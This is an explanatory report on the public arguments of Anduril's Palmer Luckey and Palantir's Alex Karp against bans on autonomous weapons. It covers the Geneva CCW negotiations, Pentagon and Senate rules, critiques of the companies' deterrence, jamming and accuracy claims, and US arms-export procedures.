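# Defense technology firms' public arguments against autonomous weapons bans

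## Autonomous weapons, the proposed bans and the companies that object

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to outlaw weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In the United States, two technology executives have become prominent opponents of a ban. Palmer Luckey founded Anduril Industries, which makes military drones and the software that connects them. Alex Karp runs Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Both argue that democracies would lose by renouncing AI weapons because their rivals would keep building them. The Red Cross, a coalition of campaign groups and roughly a hundred governments disagree and want binding international rules.

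### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A cruise missile that flies itself to coordinates an officer entered is not autonomous in this sense, because the officer selected the target.

An army unit could send a drone to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defense radar under one of three levels of human control. In the first, the drone's software spots a vehicle that appears to be the radar, sends back a picture and circles until an operator approves the strike. This is called having a human in the loop, because a person must approve each attack before it happens. In the second, the drone attacks by default while an operator watches the video and can call it off. In the third, the unit loads a description of the radar and a search area, launches the drone and has no further contact with it. The second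 and third drones are autonomous weapons because they can attack without a person's approval, and the first is not.

The degree of human control matters most when the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that needs human approval then cannot attack, and a supervised drone loses contact with its supervisor. A fully autonomous drone keeps working, which is a large part of its appeal to armies. These distinctions are also hard to write into a treaty, because all three drones could be the same aircraft with different settings.

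Weapons that fire without anyone's approval are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Sailors can switch it off, but an attack lasts seconds, so in practice they usually don't intervene. Israel's Harpy, a small exploding aircraft that dates from around 1990, circles an area after launch until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the source without any human involvement.

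AI allows weapons to recognize a much wider range of targets. Phalanx reacts to fast objects flying at the ship and Harpy to radar emissions, and few civilians match either profile. Newer software can pick out trucks or people from camera images, in places where civilians drive trucks too. Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), though that term also covers weapons with a human in the loop.

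### What a ban would forbid

In this dispute, a "ban" can mean two different things. One is a total ban, under which no state could make or use any autonomous weapon. Read strictly, that would outlaw Phalanx and all newer autonomous weapons, and it is hard to imagine a navy accepting it.

The other is a two-part treaty, which forbids some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has recommended this since 2021. It would forbid autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and it would forbid any autonomous weapon that targets people. For everything else it proposes limits:

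- on targets, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature;
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and at what scale;
- on the setting, for example by keeping the weapon away from places where civilians are present;
- on the human role, so that a person can supervise the weapon and step in or shut it down in time.

Under these rules the radar-hunting drone might well stay legal if its users operated it only in a small area without civilians, for a short time, and could still call it off. The same drone with software that hunts for men carrying rifles would be illegal everywhere. Phalanx, which shoots at missiles over open sea, would probably stay legal.

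Public discussion often blurs the two proposals. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss press account in which nearly 100 countries favor negotiating a ban on all weapons that kill without a human's final order to fire. But the drafts that diplomats argued over included both prohibitions and restrictions, as the Red Cross proposal does. An argument that defeats the case for a total ban may not defeat the Red Cross proposal, so the companies' arguments need to be checked against each.

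### The talks in Geneva

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. This meant drafting parts of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty.

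The group's Dutch chair produced a series of drafts. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On September 5, 2026, all 128 members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text before it was agreed.

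That left the decision on a treaty to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and a majority at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

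*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting almost hour by hour and shows most clearly how that majority ended up with so little. Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva organization that favors a treaty, so his judgments call for some caution, but his sequence of events is specific. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though the promise of a treaty was gone. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

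The members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward.

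The Swiss view is partly right, because the experts have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that states had pledged to develop new rules within two years, but that Russia's opposition had weakened the pledge. Whether those rules will be legally binding is as undecided as it was in 2023, and every member still has a veto. Stanciuc relays remarks by two EU diplomats, who told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. A ban through the CCW looks very unlikely before 2028 and not much more likely afterwards. Løvold concludes that supporters must now pursue one outside it. Governments did that with the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never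 joined.

### What American rules require

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so the main specific limits on American ones come from the Pentagon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against sudden attack, such as Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews.

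The directive neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, though people sometimes describe it as a rule that keeps a human in the loop. Its key phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. A commander who studies the map, concludes that no civilians are near and launches the unaccompanied drone has arguably exercised all the judgment the directive requires.

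The 2023 review process was still in place in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee put a fuller set of rules into its draft of the annual defense policy bill. The draft keeps the phrase about human judgment and adds specific requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, let operators intervene or end an attack, provide adequate monitoring data, and record how the software selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

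Taken literally, the requirements on supervision and intervention would be awkward for a drone that nobody can contact after launch, and they are fairly close to the last of the Red Cross's proposed limits. But the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The committee's draft binds no one until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. If that happens, the biggest change may be that undoing the rules would take another act of Congress, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

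### Anduril, Palantir and what they stand to gain

Luckey started Anduril in 2017, three years after he sold his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook for $2 billion. Anduril sells anti-drone defenses, undersea vehicles, unmanned aircraft and Lattice, the software that connects them. Its best-known product is the FQ-44 Fury, which Luckey calls the Air Force's first autonomous fighter jet. "Autonomous" here refers to how the jet flies, and an aircraft that flies itself is an autonomous weapon only if it also selects and attacks targets by itself. In an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded on May 7, Luckey said Anduril had about 7,000 employees. His interviewer, Peter Robinson, said the company had revenue of $1 billion in 2024, projected revenue of about $4.3 billion for 2026 and a valuation of around $60 billion.

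Palantir is older and more profitable than Anduril, and its products are further from the weapons themselves. Karp co-founded it in 2003, and its shares have traded publicly since 2020. Its revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, a little more than half of it from governments. Its military software combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and helps officers find targets and decide what to do about them. Most of that work can be done with a human in the loop, so a ban would probably affect Palantir less directly than Anduril. How much less would depend on whether the treaty covered software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them.

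Anduril is unusually exposed to a ban because of how it does business. Traditional contractors often develop a weapon at the government's expense and add a fee. Luckey explained in the Hoover Institution interview that Anduril designs products with its own money and then tries to sell them; it put $900 million into the Fury and its factory. He claims a profit margin of about 40 percent on the most mature products and says that all of the company's money goes back into research and development. Anduril's $60 billion valuation is roughly fourteen times its annual sales. Investors who pay that much are betting that governments will buy far more autonomous equipment than they do now, and a broad ban would make that much less likely.

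Since the autumn, Luckey has also helped advise the Pentagon on what it needs. On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare with three co-directors: Luckey, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Their findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). In his memo, Hegseth names AI, autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change how wars are fought, and asks the project to identify the weapons troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them.

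Reporters objected within days that SpaceX and Anduril could both profit from the study's recommendations (McQue and Bowman, 2026, *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*). Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, went further and saw "innumerable conflicts of interest" in letting contractors plan the military's future. He connected this to the other large announcement in Hegseth's speech, an Autonomous Warfare Command that is due by October 2027 and will have its own budget and purchasing powers. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Luckey still has an interest in the study's result, although the academic, policy and industry experts who will support its three directors may dilute his influence.

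Luckey has explained the conflict of interest better than his critics have. Asked in May whether the whole Pentagon should adopt Anduril's sales model, he said no, citing the example of a private laboratory that develops defenses against biological weapons with its own money. Such a laboratory would profit from a scare. Luckey said he would never exploit that himself, but thought an industry could not work that way because "someone is gonna follow the incentive". He has a milder version of the same incentive, since he sells autonomous aircraft and helps write the military's list of needs. This doesn't make his case against a ban wrong, but it does mean that his word counts for little where the evidence is classified or missing.

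He seems to accept as much. In May 2026 he advised people not to trust him and to ask the military users instead. That is good advice about whether a drone works, and few company founders offer it. It helps much less with a ban, because a soldier who has watched a drone find its target through jamming has no special knowledge of whether China would keep a treaty. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which has no product to sell, is also worth asking about the equipment. The Senate draft would have the office check autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

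## The companies' arguments against a ban

Luckey made his fullest public case in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025), a TED talk on April 8, 2025. It opened with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days, its crewed ships and jets are too few to matter, and Taiwan falls within weeks. He then replayed the invasion with autonomous drones, submarines and fighters already in place, and China's troops never reached the shore. Luckey did not bring up a ban himself. His host, the technologist Bilawal Sidhu, raised the subject afterwards by asking about people who think nobody should build killer robots, and Luckey answered, "I love killer robots."

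The talk and the answers contain five arguments:

- Authoritarian states will build these weapons whatever America does, and they won't share its scruples.
- China has more ships, missiles and troops, and by Luckey's figure 232 times the shipbuilding capacity. Only autonomous systems can offset those numbers, and a China that expects to lose will not attack.
- A mine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armor is morally worse than one that can.
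- Armies have used autonomous weapons for decades, so it is too late to keep Pandora's box shut.
- Remote control is no substitute, because an enemy can jam the link and a large war would need too many pilots.

### Karp's essay and the 22 points

Karp's best-known essay in this debate opposes halting the development of AI but does not discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons. "Our Oppenheimer Moment" (Karp, 2023) appeared in The New York Times in July 2023 as a reply to an open letter that had called, a few months earlier, for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. A reader could accept most of the essay and still support the Red Cross proposal.

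He even asked for regulation, with "moats and guardrails" to limit how freely AI programs could connect themselves to electrical grids, air traffic control, and defense and intelligence networks, and he wanted machines to remain subordinate to their creators. But he also argued that America's rivals "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology and that hesitating would harm the United States. That argument applies to any ban.

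In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reported 32 million views within days and read the passage on AI weapons as a message to employees who resist military work. In the summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska repeat the line about theatrical debates almost word for word. They add that somebody will certainly build AI weapons, so the only question is who and for what purpose, and that AI deterrence is about to replace atomic deterrence. The summary omits the guardrails, though it includes points about free email and the private lives of politicians.

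### Who in the industry wants a human in the loop

Defense executives have not agreed on whether a person must approve each attack, and Luckey's own statements are hard to reconcile. In Sydney in August 2022, he promised that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop". The same evening he predicted wars with perhaps billions of robots, far too many for people to pilot one by one. Scott-Stevenson, who reported on the event, thought the promise and the prediction were at odds. They conflict if "human in the loop" means that a person approves each attack. But Luckey explained it as having a person "directly responsible" for any life-or-death decision, and a commander can be responsible for a thousand drones without approving any of their attacks.

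The same ambiguity appeared in the autumn of 2024. Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the drone maker Shield AI, told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because "no one wants that". Five days later, at Pepperdine University, Luckey mocked the idea that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. TechCrunch asked Anduril what he had meant, and Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* reproduces the answers. A spokesperson said Luckey was not proposing that robots kill people on their own and was only worried about "bad people using bad AI". Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens had earlier spoken of an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" for lethal decisions. The spokesperson said he had meant that someone must be accountable, not necessarily that a human always makes the decision.

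After those two clarifications, it is hard to tell what Anduril would refuse to build. In December 2025, Luckey told Fox News that life-and-death decisions were "too morally fraught" to make without the best technology available, whatever it was (Thubron, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*).

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anduril, rejects a yes-or-no choice on autonomy. He told TechCrunch that it is more like a set of dials, which elected officials should adjust once they understand what an enemy might do. He warned against a rigid rule that would make American soldiers press a button for every shot while China's weapons fired by themselves. His argument applies to requiring a human in the loop everywhere, but it has little force against the Red Cross proposal, which also allows different degrees of autonomy and forbids only a few uses.

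The most official version of the case came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. Unlike Luckey in his talk, the commission judged in its 2021 report that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures, and it did not support a global prohibition. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes the commission's view that Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones".

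### Would rivals keep a treaty?

The commission did not fully believe that itself. It also advised the US government to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Xi Jinping gave Joe Biden such a commitment in November 2024. Nobody outside China can check it, but the US government would have had no reason to ask for it if it thought all Chinese promises were worthless.

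The best precedent for ban supporters is the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. A Chinese state company was advertising such a weapon at the time, and the US Army was developing one. China, Russia and the United States all joined, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon anywhere. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who campaigns for a ban, has argued that "the best time to ban such weapons is before they're available", as Scott-Stevenson reported. That approach worked for blinding lasers, but some autonomous weapons are already available.

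The landmine treaty is a more mixed case. Although the great powers stayed outside it, exports of antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and the United States largely gave up using them for decades. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against both landmines and autonomous weapons, takes this as proof that a treaty can change the behavior of countries that never sign it. Then Russia mined much of eastern Ukraine, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. That December the General Assembly still backed it by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Luckey could fairly point out that the countries leaving had the most reason to fear Russia, which had never joined.

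A ban would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a drone's owner can change its settings in an afternoon. The landmine and blinding-laser treaties have no standing inspectors, and have relied mostly on stigma and on their members giving up little. If autonomy is as decisive as the companies believe, governments will be much more tempted to cheat on a ban.

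How much cheating would matter depends on the ban. A democracy that gave up every autonomous weapon while China secretly kept its own could lose a war. The prohibitions proposed by the Red Cross require less trust. In Luckey's Taiwan scenario, nearly all the targets are missiles, bombers, ships and fighters, which are military by nature. Only the "robotic sentries" on the beaches look plainly illegal under the proposal, because they would presumably shoot at people. The proposed limits on area and duration and the requirement for human supervision would restrict his plan more, since his swarms must fight over a wide area and react faster than anyone could follow.

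An announcement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bears on Karp's claim that adversaries will not pause. On November 20, 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the Reuters account, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he ranks the agreement among the trip's major achievements and says the race for AI supremacy will not affect it. At the time, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on the same subject.

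Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's version calls for human involvement in "major" military operations, and a general who orders ten thousand autonomous drones into the air would certainly meet that requirement. China could comply without giving up any weapons, so the agreement doesn't disprove Karp's prediction. His contempt for the debate looks less wise, though, because the two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and neither seems to regard such talks as just for show.

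Karp quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling on the power to hurt as a form of bargaining power. But in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin also argued that enemies share an interest in limiting their weapons and can do so without trusting each other much.

### Deterrence and escalation

Luckey's theory of deterrence is that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a standard 1995 paper in political science, James Fearon showed that such disagreement can cause wars between rational governments, but that an expected shift in power can too. If Beijing came to believe that American drone fleets would put Taiwan out of reach by 2032, China would have a reason to attack in 2029, even if both sides agreed on who would win in either year.

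Software is also a poor way to show strength. Satellite images can show how many drones are on a runway but not how well they fight, especially when Anduril promises to update them "at the speed of code". A rival that underestimates the drones will not be deterred. Luckey replies that Putin invaded Ukraine because he thought he could win. That is a good argument for arming Taiwan heavily and visibly, but it does not settle how many of the weapons should choose their own targets.

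He may also have chosen the wrong war as his example. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center consider a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and doubt that the United States would respond with fully autonomous weapons. A blockade is a slow confrontation in which each side tries not to fire first, and leaders would not want opaque software deciding whether to fire. The scholars expect senior officials to limit such weapons to tasks like gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines.

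One of the main reasons governments give for wanting rules on autonomous weapons is that the weapons could start or widen a war. A 2025 UN resolution lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In a May 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, Luckey responded to the late Henry Kissinger's warning that nobody can tell what happens when AI fighters on both sides meet. He said Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He also said that engineers can build targeting software that responds identically every time, and that he would bet his life it would never mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer.

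This doesn't answer Kissinger, who was asking about two systems. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs for the same biology textbook. One set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each program was perfectly predictable on its own, but together they raised the price by roughly 27 percent a round until the book cost almost $24 million. Each seller knew its own rule but not the other's, and two air forces would be in the same position.

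### Mines, machines and blame

The mine is Luckey's favorite example, and he has used it at least since Pepperdine. It works well against a total ban. The Red Cross itself regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and a rule that outlawed discriminating mines while leaving crude ones legal would be perverse. But the Red Cross proposal does not do that. A mine that fires only at armored vehicles would meet the proposal's limit on targets, though it would still have to meet the other limits. Luckey's comparison also assumes that the alternative is a crude mine, when an army could instead lay no mine or use one that a soldier sets off.

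His point about history has the same weakness. He cited missiles that home in on radars, which he dates to before the Vietnam War, and the Aegis system on American destroyers, which can fire on targets by itself. These examples show that militaries have long allowed machines to fire by themselves, but not that machines which pick out people on a street should be legal. Countries can also give up a weapon after they have used it. Armies killed tens of thousands of soldiers with poison gas in the First World War. Nearly every country has since renounced chemical weapons, and by 2023 the members of the treaty banning them had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Some governments have cheated, but gas is no longer a standard weapon.

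Another objection, which Human Rights Watch has raised since 2012, is that nobody may be to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. The commander who launched the weapon may not have foreseen what it would do, the programmer was even less directly involved, and no court can punish the machine. Luckey takes the problem seriously. Gizmodo's *Palmer Luckey Says It’s a ‘Certainty’ That Future AI Will Kill* reports that he told Bloomberg in 2024 it was a "certainty" that AI would kill people it should not. He also said that people must stay accountable because nothing else would push armies to do better.

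The companies reply that a commander is responsible for an autonomous weapon just as for a missile. That is sensible as long as the commander can predict what the weapon will do. The Red Cross's rule against unpredictable weapons requires the same predictability, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. In the TED talk, Luckey suggested asking of each use whether it is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross have jointly called for specific prohibitions and restrictions, which also address problems one at a time.

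### Jamming and numbers

Luckey's best practical argument is about jamming. At Pepperdine he added a moral version, arguing that an army without precise weapons that can get through jamming will use bigger bombs and kill more bystanders (quoted in Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*).

The war in Ukraine suggests that armies have other ways around the problem. Both sides now fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. With others, the pilot locks on to a target and software then steers the last stretch without a radio link. In both cases a person still selects the target. The number of drones is also less of an obstacle than he suggests. Ukraine has been using well over a million small drones a year, most with a pilot for each flight.

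But a cable of 10 or 20 kilometers is too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, and a pilot cannot lock on to a ship that is still over the horizon when the link fails. Luckey is probably right that some weapons will have to find their own targets in a long-range war at sea. The Belfer Center scholars partly agree with him, because they expect that better defenses against cheap semi-autonomous drones will make full autonomy more urgent.

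Luckey has also said that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human take control, according to Mind Matters (2025). But the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also disables a switch that works by radio. The weapon could abort whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming. If it continues instead, nobody can stop it when something goes wrong.

### The alleged campaign at the United Nations

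At Pepperdine, Luckey also claimed that "many of our adversaries" were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. In the same conversation he called himself a propagandist who would "twist the truth", so the claim needs checking.

The votes do not fit the claim that countries such as Russia were secretly promoting a ban. Russia opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, saying it would undermine the existing Geneva talks, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). A month after Luckey spoke, a committee of the Assembly adopted the next resolution by 161 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

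In 2025 the United States joined Russia and North Korea in opposing the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly passed it that December by 164 votes to 6, with China and Iran abstaining, United Nations records show. The United States had supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor a year later, arguing that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On October 29, 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

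The little evidence for the charge comes from China's position. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such weapons so narrowly, for instance as ones that nobody can switch off once started, that the ban would have covered almost nothing China was likely to build. A suspicious reader could call that a trick, but supporting such a narrow ban is very different from campaigning for the broad rules that the Red Cross wants. Those rules have had open sponsors, notably Austria.

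### What is known about accuracy

*Autonomous Weapons Gain Support* reports that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who served on Schmidt's commission, predicted that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. The argument for the smarter mine depends on the same prediction. The prediction may well be true, but the public evidence for it is poor.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones in Ukraine that hit their target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. This supports what Luckey says about jamming, but the estimate concerns drones whose pilots had already chosen the target. It doesn't measure how often software would choose the wrong target, and no government appears to have published an error rate for weapons that choose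 their own targets.

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender, software that recommended targets by marking people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that officers often approved its suggestions in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputed their account. If the officers were right, human review did little to catch the errors, which should trouble ban supporters as well as the companies.

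Software with a low error rate can still attack many civilians if they far outnumber the military targets. Suppose it classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly and watches a road where 100 military vehicles pass among 9,900 civilian ones. It will attack 99 of each, so half the vehicles it attacks will be civilian. Luckey's destroyer is about the easiest target there is, a large and distinctive ship with few civilians around it, so accuracy that would be excellent at sea could be disastrous on a road full of refugees.

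## Selling weapons to allies under government export control

Luckey wants American allies, as well as American forces, to have autonomous weapons. He has said for years that the United States should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store". In a May 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, he argued that Americans should not die for countries whose own people won't fight, but should equip any country that wants to defend itself. He said the United States must also deliver weapons on time, keep them in stock, and recognize that buyers can turn to China or Russia. He would withhold some systems, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, even from allies.

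He then raised the objection that perhaps America should keep tight control of its weapons and not let the Japanese and the Germans "do their own thing", given what happened last time. He called this a reasonable critique. He answered that after wars that lasted 20 years and cost trillions, American voters will not support another large ground war on someone else's behalf, even for a good cause, so allies will have to do their own fighting.

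That is a good reason to arm allies, but it doesn't address the worry behind the objection, that a buyer may misuse or lose a weapon. Luckey cited Afghanistan as a country that did not care to defend itself once the Americans had left, but it also illustrates this risk. The United States had spent years equipping the Afghan army, and the Pentagon estimated that about $7 billion worth of American-supplied equipment was still in the country when the Taliban took over. Much of it was hard to use without trained crews and foreign mechanics, whereas a drone that finds its own targets needs less skill from whoever ends up with it.

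Karp is less worried about history. The summary of his book with Zamiska says that "the postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone", and these are the same two countries that Luckey's imagined critic names. Karp and Zamiska consider Germany's disarmament an overcorrection that is now harming Europe, and they warn that Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia. They argue for rearmament in general, and the summary does not discuss who should sell the weapons or on what terms.

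### Who should choose the buyers

Luckey's rule is to sell to whomever the US government allows. In March 2026 he told the New York Post that a defense company that goes beyond the law in choosing its customers is really asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) set the remark beside Anthropic's refusal to allow the Pentagon some uses of its AI. At a New York Times conference in November, Luckey said, "I'm a dog on a chain and I need to be kept that way" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palmer Luckey at DealBook*). He had just complained that nobody in the West wants Ukraine to win, so he can evidently accept a policy he thinks is wrong.

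Karp has been more selective about customers. He says that Palantir was never in Russia, and the company told investors in its 2020 prospectus that it did not work with the Chinese Communist Party and had chosen not to host its software in China. Palantir presented this as its own decision and said it might limit its growth. Luckey's rule is more sensible if it lets companies turn customers away and only bars them from selling to those their government has refused. Karp could easily accept that version. Taken literally, the rule would also bar Palantir from going beyond the law in deciding whom to work with, which Luckey probably doesn't intend.

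### How an American weapon gets abroad

Suppose Japan wants to buy an armed drone from an American company. The drone is on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of military items, so nobody may export it without the government's permission. The list also covers technical data, so emailing the design drawings to an engineer in Tokyo counts as an export.

Japan can then buy the drone in one of two ways. In a commercial sale, the company signs a contract with Japan and applies to the State Department for a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). In a government-to-government sale, the United States buys the drone from the company and resells it to Japan. The State Department approves or rejects the sale, and the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency runs it. The government route handled $117.9 billion of weapons,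 services and aid in fiscal 2024, of which foreign buyers paid for $96.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The administration must notify Congress of large sales before it completes them. For most countries the notice period is 30 days, and in 2019 it applied to major equipment worth $14 million or more and to other weapons and services worth $50 million or more, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Foreign Arms Sales* (2019). For Japan, NATO members, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the period is 15 days and the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million, the Congressional Research Service notes. If Congress does nothing, the sale goes ahead. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but it has never stopped one this way. The president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did three times in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the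 United Arab Emirates.

Luckey says decisions about selling weapons to allies should be "in the hands of the people". In practice, the president and some State Department officials make these decisions, and elected legislators have a chance to object to larger sales.

American law limits the buyer to purposes such as self-defense and internal security, and Japan would need Washington's permission before passing the drone to anyone else. Officials can check compliance later through two programs, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry for government sales and the State Department's Blue Lantern for commercial ones (Lucas and Vassalotti, 2020, *Transfer of Defense Articles*). An inspector can count the drones in a warehouse and compare serial numbers, but would find it much harder to learn how the buyer set the targeting software on the day of an attack.

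### Looser rules since 2025

The Trump administration has made several of these steps easier. The most technical change concerns the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement of 35 states that dates from 1987 and is meant to slow the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Members are supposed to treat large drones much like cruise missiles, with a strong presumption against selling any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

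The United States had been asking other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax its drone guidelines since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters said that foreign drone makers were taking business from American ones, and opponents said that the existing standards worked. In September 2025 the United States reinterpreted the rules on its own. The State Department now reviews requests for large drones much as it does requests for piloted fighters. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large American MQ-9 drones. An official told Reuters that the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China.

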